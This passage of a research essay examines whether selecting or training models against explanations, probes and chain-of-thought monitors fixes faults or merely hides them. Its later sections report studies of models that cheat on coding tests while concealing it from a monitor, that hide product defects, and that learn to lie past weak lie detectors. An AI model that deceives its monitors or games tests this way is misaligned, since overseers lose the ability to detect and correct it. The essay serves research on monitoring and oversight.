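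Cost also limits the procedure. Retraining an X-ray classifier is cheap, but a reply to MacDermott gives the hypothetical case of training runs that cost 10 billion dollars each. Under the original assumptions, a developer who can afford three runs has a 55% chance that all three fail. If they do, the developer might well use a failed model anyway or adjust one until it passes.

### Search that learns from earlier scores

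Developers rarely pick ideas at random. They look at how the last few attempts scored and try something similar to the best of them. In the discussion where MacDermott first made his case, a commenter compared this to an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best candidates in each round and varies them to make the next. Such a search can still exploit a flawed test, though more slowly than gradient descent. The commenter added that the safety of the result depends on what share of the passing models are safe, and that developers cannot accurately measure that share.

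MacDermott replied that the same worry applies to ordinary machine learning, where keeping validation separate from training works well. Someone building an image classifier could in principle get it to memorise the validation images by trying enough settings, but that would take an absurd number of tries. He admits that developers push validation scores as high as they can, unlike the random draws in his argument, but says this causes much less overfitting in practice than training does. He gives a possible example: tests that check a model's internals for correlates of scheming, which he thinks would be very easy to defeat by training but probably harder to defeat by trial and error. Evidence on how quickly reused tests lose their value in practice would help show how strong human selection is, but it doesn't affect the logic of the two cases.

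Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated what happens when later models inherit from earlier ones and higher-scoring models leave more copies. Each model is a bundle of "beliefs", and each belief has a test score and a separate true value, which is negative if the belief does harm. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it is harmful but scores well.

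In the simplest version, where test scores were unrelated to true value, deceptive beliefs should make up 25% of the starting population, and they made up 35% at the end. Stronger selection brought the population to its final state sooner but hardly changed that state. In another version, 10% of beliefs came from a cluster built to be deceptive, and deceptive beliefs made up 32% at the end. Comparing 10% with 32% overstates the rise, because beliefs from the other clusters can also be harmful and score well by chance.

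In Eicher's simulation, the developer builds each new model from the winners of the last round. MacDermott's developer starts afresh after each failure, so no discarded model affects the next one, and the two accounts don't conflict. The size of the effect in the simulation depends on Eicher's assumptions, especially that deceptive beliefs score as well on average as benign ones, so the test can't separate the two. Deception fell significantly without a loss in test performance only when Eicher combined random changes to the models with evaluators that improved and tests that changed over time. Anthropic similarly recommends adding new checks late in the process if the loop has already run many times.

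Search guided by scores can also find methods that work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several public safety benchmarks at once. Across ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, the strongest methods significantly reduced the failure they targeted. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the search had not used, to audits over several turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times larger, so the search was not just exploiting quirks of its benchmarks. But a better score on these benchmarks requires at least some change in the model's behaviour, whereas a heatmap can improve while the network's predictions stay exactly the same.

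### When training on the test might be better

A detailed reply to MacDermott accepts his arithmetic but rejects the conclusion that developers should always keep a good test out of training. It starts from Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

odds of alignment after passing = (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass) × odds before the test

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a pass changes the odds that a model is aligned. In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so the odds after a pass are even. Training on the test will probably lower the ratio, perhaps to 1, at which point a pass is no evidence of alignment. But it might also make more models aligned. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off than with MacDermott's procedure, even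 if the ratio fell to 1.

The reply gives an example in which developers ask a model whether it is aligned while it is still too weak to lie convincingly. They keep a version that passes, then continue training in a way that makes it easier for honest models to become capable than for dishonest ones. By the end every model answers yes, so the question no longer works as a test, but it may already have helped the developers select an honest model. Experiments would have to show whether something similar happens with explanations, and some researchers train models on their own explanations in the hope that it will.

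This reply also recommends a use of tests that MacDermott's example leaves out. Developers can run a good test on cheap trial models to find which training ideas tend to fail, then drop those ideas before the expensive run. This makes better use of each failure than discarding one model and drawing again from the same list. But the test scores then guide the search, so developers have to watch for ideas that do well only because they produce models the test scores too highly.

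The likelihood ratio can fall below 1, which would make choosing by the test worse than choosing at random. The reply's example is a test that rewards models for confessing few mistakes. Such a test would fail a mostly honest model that confesses its small faults and pass a dishonest one that denies everything.

Inspecting explanations could go wrong in this way because a heatmap can look odd even when it is accurate and the network is sound, or look fine when it is inaccurate and the network is bad. Suppose the X-ray developer discards every network with heat outside the lungs. If the remaining networks rely on hospital clues inside the lungs as often as the discarded ones relied on clues elsewhere, the developer has gained nothing. MacDermott's argument for choosing between models rather than training them only helps developers whose inspections are already informative.

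### Telling progress from a lost signal

The commenter who thought developers would have to stop also said that, after changing a model in response to a detector, developers mostly won't know whether they have "trained away your signal, or actually made progress". The commenter accepted that some ways of iterating exist, but said developers who use them must constantly suspect they are fooling themselves. The essay's author agreed that iteration is tricky and proposed using one detection tool to check whether training against another had really removed the fault.

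In the calculation with *h* and *g*, if the developer adjusts half of the failed models until they pass, 59% of all candidates end up passing. A passing model then has a 16% chance of being aligned if none of the adjustments produced alignment, and an 85% chance if all of them did. Because the pass rate is the same in both cases, the developer could tell them apart only with a check that played no part in the adjustments.

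MacDermott's procedure avoids this problem because it involves no repairs that the developer could misjudge. The developer needs to know only how often aligned and misaligned models pass, not why a particular model passed. But someone must measure those rates on models whose faults are already known, and a developer reading heatmaps seldom has such models.

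## The view that people select the explanation method and the reported result

The X-ray developer can get a more convincing heatmap without changing the network. A different method, colour scale or patient's image may shift the highlighted area from the metal marker to the lung. On one view of the inspection loop, people's choices of this kind cause most of the distortion, and training contributes little. Explanations could then become more convincing over time even if no network changed in response to inspection.

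### Choices that researchers leave out

Psychologists were the first to measure how such choices affect their own results. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then asked for their dates of birth. After the researchers adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the Beatles listeners were on average nearly a year and a half younger than the others. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time. The finding had to be false, because listening to a song can't change when someone was born.

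The students and the statistics were real. The finding came from what Simmons and colleagues call researcher degrees of freedom, the many choices about data and analysis that researchers make and often don't disclose. To measure their effect, they analysed 15,000 simulated samples of random numbers, in which any significant result is a false positive. One fixed analysis gives a false positive 5% of the time. The rate rises to 9.5% for a researcher who measures two related outcomes and can report either one or their average, and to 12.6% for one who runs three conditions and can leave one out. A researcher who has both options, and can also collect more data after a nonsignificant result and decide afterwards whether to control for gender, gets a false positive 60.7% of the time.

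Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity about the right choice and the wish for a significant result, not bad intentions. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one analysis can still get a misleading result, if different data would have led them to a different analysis that seemed just as reasonable. Such a researcher can honestly deny having fished for the result.

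The X-ray developer might make one heatmap with integrated gradients, see heat on the lung and stop. If the heat had been on the marker, the developer would have doubted the method and tried occlusion. Suppose each method independently puts the heat on the lung for 30% of the networks that depend on the marker. The developer would then get a reassuring heatmap for 51% of those networks, and in most of these cases would have used only one method.

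### The same freedom in explanations

Making an explanation involves many such choices, and a developer could often defend either of the options below.

| Choice | Two options |
|---|---|
| Method | Integrated gradients, or occlusion |
| Baseline | A black image as the "blank" starting point, or an average X-ray |
| Smoothing | The raw gradient, or an average over many noisy copies of the image |
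| Colour scale | Colour every pixel, or only the hottest tenth |
| Layer | Map the network's early activity, or its last layer |
| Example | A typical patient, or the patient with the clearest heatmap |
| Random seed | The first run of a method that samples at random, or the second |
| Prompt | Ask a language model for its main reason, or for every reason |

The prompt matters only for written explanations. With two options for each of the other choices, there are up to 128 versions of a heatmap. Many of them will look alike, but some of the less visible choices matter a lot.

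One example is the random seed in SHAP, a popular method for explaining models of tabular data. SHAP gives each input feature a share of the prediction, equal to the average change in the output when the feature's real value is added to different combinations of the others. Features missing from a combination take values from a background sample. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the input fixed and drew new background samples of 100 cases. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, the top feature kept first place in about 96% of runs.

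If the same feature ranks first for a loan applicant in 70% of SHAP runs, a developer who runs SHAP five times has an 83% chance of seeing a different feature rank first at least once. Choosing the most consistent variant doesn't solve this. Hwang and colleagues also tried summarising the background data as a few clusters, which made repeated runs agree much more closely. But on the same credit data, between 78% and 90% of the resulting explanations had a top three that differed from the one based on the full training data by more than the researchers' random benchmark. The clusters change the comparison that SHAP makes, so the steadier explanations measure something slightly different.

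The best evidence on the effect of prompts comes from ordinary data analysis. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents test fixed hypotheses on fixed data in nearly 5,000 runs. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the prompt openly encouraged the agent to hunt for support than when it called the hypothesis implausible. The prompt still shifted the results among analyses that a separate AI auditor had approved. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect, so most of the shift came from asking for a particular result. A developer who asks a language model to find evidence that a classifier uses the lung is making a similar request.

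### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. The interviews found that 22 of them almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations of a refused loan that differed on whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against the refusal. This person would trust the prediction with one explanation but not the other, so the choice of method determined whether the model seemed trustworthy.

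Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. For a network that predicts defendants' risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations on several defendants. On photographs, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001. But SHAP and LIME, another method that tests altered versions of an input, reached 0.90 on photographs when they scored whole patches. Ranking individual pixels is a harsh test, because two heatmaps can have their bright areas in the same place and still order thousands of pixels differently.

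Gradients and occlusion can disagree even when both are accurate, because they measure different things and a network may react differently to small and large changes. This becomes a problem when a developer picks one method and presents its result as a general account of what the network uses.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The main reasons were a method's theory or recent publication (33%), a better match with intuition (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition selects directly for plausibility. Choosing by reputation or habit doesn't favour plausible-looking explanations in any one case, but it doesn't test whether the explanation is true of the model either.

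Fourteen of the participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had a personal rule of thumb, five described no way of deciding, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The sample is tiny, but it is the most direct evidence here about what people do rather than what they could do.

### Searching for a wanted explanation

A person can also keep the explanation method fixed and search through models. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) use the title term for deliberately searching for an accurate model whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen in advance. The search works because many different models usually perform about equally well on the same data. Statisticians call these models a Rashomon set.

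A simplified X-ray classifier shows how much freedom such a set can allow. Suppose that the metal marker and the brightness of the image's border each reveal the hospital perfectly. Both have the value 1 for the hospital with more pneumonia and 0 for the other, and the classifier computes

score = *a* × marker + (1 − *a*) × border

Since the two values are always equal, the score and the accuracy are the same for every *a*. For a model of this form, SHAP multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average. If half the images come from each hospital, the marker's share for an image from the first hospital is *a*/2 and the border's is (1 − *a*)/2. SHAP therefore gives the marker all the credit when *a* = 1 and none when *a* = 0. A developer who picks the model with *a* = 0 can truthfully report that it ignores the marker, although it still predicts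 pneumonia entirely from the hospital.

This explanation is faithful to the chosen model, but it misleads readers who take it to describe the other models too, or to show what a good model of the data must use. It may be true that this network ignores the marker but false that networks trained on these images ignore it. Selection of this kind can therefore distort a report even when every published explanation would pass a test of faithfulness.

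Sharma and colleagues tested the idea on 23 public datasets. On each one they trained a random forest, a standard model built from many decision trees, with its default settings and used SHAP to find its most important feature. They then ran an automated machine learning tool, which tries many kinds of model and data preparation, for an hour. A model counted as a success for the X-hacker if it met two conditions:

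accuracy ≥ accuracy of the random forest

rank of the forest's top feature > 3

On about a third of the datasets, the tool found no model that was more accurate and also moved the feature out of the top three. On about another third, almost every more accurate model moved it out. In heart disease data, several models that outperformed the random forest also reversed the apparent effect of a patient's height.

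The tool in that experiment optimised only for accuracy, and the researchers looked through its models afterwards. In a second experiment, they searched for models with both high accuracy and low importance for a chosen feature. These goals can conflict, so they looked for models that no other model beats on one goal without doing worse on the other. The person running the search can then pick the model that ranks the feature lowest while keeping accuracy acceptable. For 15 of the 23 datasets, this search produced a successful model within an hour, and for eight of those it took less than a minute.

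Sharma and colleagues ran the search for 12 hours on each of 92 features, once with random trials and once with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next. They report that Bayesian optimisation was three times faster on average. Where it did better, it matched random search's best result about three hours early. For the remaining features, random search was ahead by about 55 minutes. The threefold figure seems to come from comparing these two leads, so it is only a rough measure of speed. For 20 of the 92 features, neither search found an acceptable model.

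The accuracy condition was also fairly lenient. A random forest with default settings is an ordinary baseline, and a model can match it while being much less accurate than the best one available. A reader who knew how accurate the best model was might not accept the X-hacker's choice.

Whether a person can manipulate an explanation depends largely on how redundant the features are. In simulations by Sharma and colleagues, credit moved freely between two features that carried the same information, but less freely as noise made them differ. If all the features were independent, nobody could shift the credit without losing accuracy. Chest X-rays have plenty of redundancy, since Zech and colleagues found that they contain many clues to the hospital they came from.

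### Selection built into the software and the settings

The choice of software can affect how much room there is for X-hacking. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared two automated tools, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. They defined a score for how easily someone could choose among the explanations:

explanation hackability = 1 − largest share of good models that rank the same feature near the top

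A score of 0.6 means that even the most widely shared feature is near the top in only 40% of the good models. H2O produced fewer good models than AutoGluon, but their explanations varied more, which left its users more exposed to manipulation. Part of that gap may come from the measurements, because Woźnica and colleagues measured importance the same way for all AutoGluon models but differently for H2O's neural networks than for its other models. They also treat a score of 0 as ruling out manipulation, which is too strong because models that all agree on one feature can still disagree about the rest.

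An analyst can influence the outcome without wanting any particular explanation. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 simple models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, varying the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. The most and least regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but relied on different genes. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for strongly regularised models in 73 of 100 splits of the data, but was not among the top 50 for weakly regularised models in any of them.

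Researchers often try a range of settings and average the explanations. When Bensmail simulated 350 researchers doing this, none of them looking for a particular gene, the centre of each researcher's range largely predicted which model the final list of genes would most resemble (rank correlation 0.92). Averaging also caused a different problem from X-hacking. In 43 of 50 simulated reports, the list combined genes from strongly and weakly regularised models more fully than any single model had, so the list as a whole was not a faithful explanation of any one model.

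### Can anyone detect the selection?

Sharma and colleagues propose two checks. A reviewer with the data could run an automated search, plot how the explanation varies across good models, and see where the published explanation falls. An explanation at the far edge of that range would be suspicious. The reviewer could also compare the analysis code with the published description and with normal practice in the field.

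The plot can reveal only unusual explanations. If good models are evenly split on whether height raises or lowers the risk of heart disease, either result will look normal, even if somebody searched for it. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence of X-hacking in real use, but the lack of known cases isn't very reassuring, partly because the plot would miss cases like this.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied the detection of cherry-picking in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change would have reversed a decision. In their example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The bank's stated rule is to give the explanation with the fewest changes, so it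 cherry-picked when it gave the one with two changes instead of the one with a single change.

A bank could avoid breaking its own rule by looking at the explanations before choosing the rule. Hinns and colleagues also show how a provider can hide a preference behind a rule that often produces ties. In one test, the provider claimed to be minimising the number of changes but secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked ten cases found nothing wrong, but eight of 100 cases broke the stated rule.

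Random variation between runs can also hide this selection. Hinns and colleagues paired runs that could change any feature with runs that could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so an auditor looking at that number would have thought it better. Even with the full code, an auditor can't know which other runs the provider tried and left out. Hinns and colleagues conclude that standard, reproducible procedures are a better safeguard than detection afterwards.

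### Choosing a method by known faults

The strongest reply to this view is that trying several methods can be good practice. A laboratory that tests five thermometers in boiling water and keeps the one that reads 100 degrees is also selecting by result, but it already knows what the correct reading is. Gelman and Loken themselves call it "completely reasonable" for scientists to refine their hypotheses in light of the data.

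The X-ray developer could do something similar before looking at any heatmap of the real network. The developer would train one group of trial networks on images in which a marker alone determines the label, so that they have to use it, and another group on images with no such link. The developer would then keep the heatmap method that highlights the marker for the first group but not for the second, and accept its result on the real network, even if it looks bad. Developers can also reject bad methods by scrambling a network's weights and checking whether the heatmap changes.

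Researchers are also developing tests for sets of equally good models. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) starts from the principle that two models should get the same explanation if and only if they work the same way. Its test, AXE, identified the correct explanation despite a deliberate attempt at manipulation. But AXE distinguishes models by differences in their predictions on realistic inputs, so it would be of little use in the marker and border example, where the predictions are identical on every real image.

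Calibration still leaves researchers some freedom to choose which method and result to report. Suppose a developer tries all 16 methods named by Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents, and none is better than a coin toss at telling whether a trial network uses the marker. With ten trial networks, there is a 59% chance that at least one method gets eight or more right. With 40 networks, the chance that at least one method matches that success rate, by getting 32 or more right, is about one in 700. The developer therefore needs enough known faults to make it unlikely that a method does well by luck.

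Known faults are hard to obtain outside such experiments. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that established measures of faithfulness typically need known right answers, synthetic data or a single model, which limits their use on real problems. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. A method that reliably finds the trial marker, which is bright and sits in one corner, may still miss the clues that identify the hospital, which fill most of a real X-ray.

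## The view that explanations can be corrected through training

According to Hochberg's model, when the X-ray developer penalises heat outside the lung, training will often favour concealing the network's use of the marker. Supporters of such penalties expect a better outcome, because a network penalised for every visible use of the marker may come to rely on the lung instead, which would improve the network as well as the heatmap.

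### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned this idea into a general method. An expert marks the parts of each training image that should not matter, and training then minimises

loss = classification error + λ₁ × Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

The mask A is 1 for each pixel the expert has ruled out and 0 for the rest. The gradient g is taken, at each pixel, of the sum of the network's log class probabilities. The penalty adds up the squared gradients at the ruled-out pixels across all images, and λ₁ plays the role of the earlier λ. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small, as in much ordinary training. The formula does not require large gradients on the lung, because a network that is already confident about an image may have small gradients everywhere.

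Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square indicated the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right. With the penalty on the squares, accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for digits without squares, so the penalty must have changed how the network classified the digits and not just its heatmap.

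Another of their experiments suggests that the penalty worked so well because another, equally accurate rule was available. A network could classify small coloured images by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Ordinary training always led to the corner rule, but when the penalty covered the corners, the network switched to the top-row rule. Masks for 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, were enough if every training step included some of them.

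λ₁ is hard to choose by validation accuracy because the validation images usually contain the same misleading cue as the training images, so a network that still uses the cue tends to score higher on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the classification error are about the same size. At much higher values, their network did no better than guessing.

They also cover cases where nobody knows in advance which pixels to rule out. The developer trains a series of networks, each with a penalty on its gradients wherever earlier networks had large ones, and an expert then picks the network with the best reasons. The expert is still selecting by inspection, but the candidates are trained to differ, whereas ten restarts may all depend on the marker. On the digits, one round was enough to restore normal accuracy, though the last networks in the series sometimes relied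 on the grey squares again.

### Correcting a plant-disease model

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the method to a real research problem. They trained a network to detect a fungal disease in discs of sugar beet leaf, using images that record many wavelengths of light. Its accuracy was 99%, which seemed too high for such a difficult task. Heatmaps showed that for diseased leaves the network relied on the agar, the jelly under the leaf, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar did reflect light differently under diseased leaves.

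A plant biologist judged that the network was always wrong to rely on the background, and the researchers penalised gradients there. They applied the penalty at the network's last convolutional layer, where the activity still corresponds roughly to places in the image. The new heatmaps highlighted the leaf, and often the spots on it.

The researchers had no images free of the misleading cue, so they made some by overwriting the background of the test images. When they filled it with the average colour of whole images, the original network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%. When they used the average colour of the background areas instead, the scores were 81% and 87%. The correction added 32 points in one test and 6 in the other, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how the cue is removed. On ordinary images, accuracy fell from 99% to 95%, which is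 acceptable if the lost points had come from relying on the agar.

The same procedure failed on ordinary colour photographs of the leaves. The network kept using the background to some extent, whatever settings the researchers tried. They attribute this to the corrected network's having relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which colour photographs don't record. Without a good alternative in the data, the penalty couldn't stop the network from using the agar.

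Schramowski and colleagues also penalised a network that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photographs. Afterwards, the heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, but accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The change in the heatmaps is much weaker evidence of success than the plant result, because the training had directly rewarded cleaner heatmaps.

### When the heatmap improves but the model doesn't

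Ross and colleagues based their method on a condition: correcting explanations should correct behaviour if the explanations "faithfully describe a model's underlying behavior". A gradient describes behaviour only very close to the image in question. Suppose that a marker's brightness *z* is 0 when it is absent and 1 when it is present, and that a network computes

score = 3*z*² − 2*z*³

The gradient is 6*z* − 6*z*², which is zero at both 0 and 1. Every training image therefore gets a clean heatmap and a penalty of zero, yet the score goes from 0 to 1 when the marker appears.

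Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found the same pattern in a small trained network. Its decision boundary was unaffected by the forbidden feature at every training point but depended on it in between. They also proved, for a simplified class of models, that the penalty controls behaviour away from the training points only if the model is very smooth, meaning its output can't change direction quickly. Forcing a network to be that smooth can make it less accurate.

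Heo and colleagues' alternative keeps the expert's mask but does not use the heatmap. During training, the developer searches for the change to the pixels forbidden by the mask that most harms the network's predictions, then penalises the network's errors on the altered image. The researchers compared the approaches by accuracy on the group of images where each network did worst.

| Training | Digits beside a decoy | Plant disease | Skin lesions |
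|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Altered pixels | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The gradient penalty beat ordinary training every time, so correcting heatmaps helped. Altering the pixels helped more, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the expert's knowledge of what is irrelevant, and that a developer can often use this knowledge without an explanation. The exception was the digit images, where half of each image was irrelevant and every pixel in that half revealed the answer. That was too many pixels for the search to cover, and the two methods worked far better together than either did alone.

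The worst-group figures for skin lesions also don't show that the gradient penalty lowered accuracy on cancers. Many harmless lesions in the data appear beside a coloured patch, so an ordinary network does badly on harmless lesions without one. The penalty raised accuracy on those from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%.

A later repair, *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), penalises gradients throughout a region around each training image. In the one-pixel example, the score would have to stay flat over a wider range at both ends, leaving less room for a rise in the middle. The method beat earlier ones on all the datasets tested and could still effectively reduce reliance on misleading cues when only 20% of the training images had masks. But *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that after related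 corrections, information about a misleading cue can remain in a network's internal features and affect its predictions.

A text classifier can satisfy the penalty while still using words that people consider unimportant. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained classifiers of film reviews so that attention in the top layer fell on the words people had marked as important. They then scored how well several explanation methods picked out those words, with 50 as chance. The score for top-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6. For four of the five methods not used in training, the score changed by less than half a point, and for the fifth it rose from 59.0 to 64.5. The classifier had kept using the other words in its lower layers, which top-layer attention doesn't show.

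These classifiers nevertheless did slightly better on reviews from other sources, mainly because fewer training runs turned out badly. A developer who saw the tidy attention and the better test scores would naturally, but wrongly, credit the attention for the scores. When Ferreira and colleagues forced a close match to the words people had chosen, using a method that tracks attention through all layers, every explanation method showed the change, and one independent score rose from 57.5 to 81.3. Performance fell from 93.0 to 90.8 on familiar reviews and from 91.0 to 89.6 on one outside set, so the classifier apparently needed more than those words.

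Viviano and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch in chest X-rays. In one test, the direction of the X-ray beam through the patient was correlated with pneumonia in the training data, and the researchers reversed the correlation in the test data. An ordinary network scored 0.20, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A gradient penalty improved the heatmaps' overlap with the marked regions from 0.10 to 0.17 but raised the score only to 0.49. The best network was trained with a penalty on differences in its internal activity between the real image and a copy with the background scrambled. It scored 0.68, but its heatmaps overlapped the marked regions less than the ordinary network's did.

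### Should internals be off limits?

Researchers now debate similar training for language models, with probes or written reasoning in place of heatmaps. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes on AI, takes the strictest position, that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on its reasoning or on anything an interpretability tool finds inside it. People use those tools to detect misbehavior, he argues, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them.

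Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training optimises some proxy for the behaviour developers want. Ratings of answers are one such proxy, and models learn to exploit them too. Developers accept that risk when they train on outputs, so a ban that covers only internals needs evidence that training on internals is riskier, and he thinks nobody has gathered enough. Some goals may also be much easier to specify through internals, such as getting a model to act well for the right reasons rather than because it has noticed a test.

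Nanda also gives a condition for success that fits the heatmap experiments. Training tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss. If the model can do the task only by getting round a probe, the probe has to be extremely robust. If the model can also do the task as intended, getting round the probe only has to be harder than doing so. Unlike the colour photographs of leaves, the coloured images offered an easy second rule. The film-review classifier had an easy way round through its lower layers.

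He thinks developers who train against a frozen probe can probably fit a new one afterwards that works. He is more worried about refitting the probe every hundred steps and continuing to train, because this may produce a model whose internals no probe can read.

Bronson Schoen objected that the case for a ban rests on keeping a held-out detector, so the demand for evidence isn't arbitrary. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning and then its internals, but one who trains on the internals and then sees no more faults has nothing left to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method until somebody proves it causes concealment, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, and one may still work when another fails. He added that researchers have yet to show that interpretability is a reliable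 test, so it isn't clear how much a ban would protect.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes using some proxies in training and saving others for evaluation. This works less well the more the two sets' blind spots overlap. Suppose a training detector and a held-out detector each catch 80% of faults, and training leaves only the faults the training detector misses. The held-out detector still catches 80% of those if the two fail independently, but only 25% if it shares three quarters of the training detector's blind spot.

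The essay also cites results suggesting that strong or varied detectors are safer to train on. In one experiment, the research organisation FAR used lie detectors to label training data for a model whose raters preferred lies that went undetected. With a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that lied more than 85% of the time. With detectors that caught more than about 80%, or with a strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model, the models lied less than 25% of the time. The essay tentatively concludes that developers should train on some proxies, perhaps many, and preferably in targeted ways, such as describing a detected fault in words, deriving a general principle from it and training on the principle.

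### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Two papers from October 2026 reward written reasoning for being informative. In Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, no monitor takes part in the training. The model makes several attempts at each task, and each attempt earns

reward = log(probability of the output given its own reasoning / average probability of that output given the reasoning from every attempt)

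divided by the output's length. Suppose there are four attempts, and an answer has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three texts. The average is 0.275, and the logarithm is about 1.07. If the answer is equally likely after all four texts, the reward is zero, however sensible the reasoning sounds. In expectation this estimates mutual information, or how much the reasoning tells a reader about the output beyond what the prompt already does.

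The method caps the reward for the most informative quarter of the texts, so that the gains have to come from the rest. It also limits how far the outputs that follow a given text can differ from those of the original model. Otherwise, training could raise the reward by giving ordinary phrases meanings that no outside reader would know.

Anwar and colleagues first tried to repair damaged models, including one they had trained to pass visible programming tests while hiding its cheating from a monitor. Hidden tests then showed which programs were correct.

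| Model | Cheats | Correct programs | Cheats caught by the monitor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| No limit on changed outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Undetected cheats fell from about 85 to about 17 per 100 programs, though most of the remaining cheats still got past the monitor. The average reasoning text became more than four times as long, but the row for length shows that extra words alone did much less. As with the coloured images, a better alternative was already available. Most of the improvement in correct programs came from the model writing a different kind of reasoning, which the damaged model would already have followed with correct code.

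Made-up documents had led another damaged model, a customer-service assistant, to hide product defects and disguise its reasoning. After the repair, it denied defects in 24.5% of the relevant cases, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%.

The trade-off between monitorability and brevity was clearest in a third model, which the researchers had trained to reason briefly. On difficult science questions, the repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, as rated by a language model, and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which wasn't part of the repair training, it recovered 24% and kept 73%.

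Undamaged models improved too. On one set of harmful requests, a monitor's accuracy at predicting whether the answer would be safe rose from 64% to 75%, and the reasoning became slightly shorter. Unsafe answers also became rarer on that set, which could have made them easier to predict, but on another set they did not become rarer and accuracy still rose from 65% to 70%. The evidence on faithfulness is more mixed. When researchers tested this by cutting the reasoning short, the reasoning influenced the outcome more than before in the programming and customer-service models, but not on the harmful requests.

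### Rewarding reasoning that admits an influence

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a judge. They added something to a task, such as a suggested answer or a reason to lie, and defined the target behaviour it should produce. One call to the judge checked whether the final answer showed that behaviour. A separate call, which did not include the answer, checked whether the reasoning cited the addition as a reason and committed to the behaviour.

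| | Reasoning cites the addition | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shows the target behaviour | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not | −2 | 0 |

They also tried two methods in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has extra guidance on describing the addition's role. Three other language models, which had no part in the training, then served as monitors. Fu and colleagues' main score rose in all 27 combinations of the three models, three methods and three monitors, by between 0.01 and 30.5 points out of 100, although scores on some individual tasks fell considerably.

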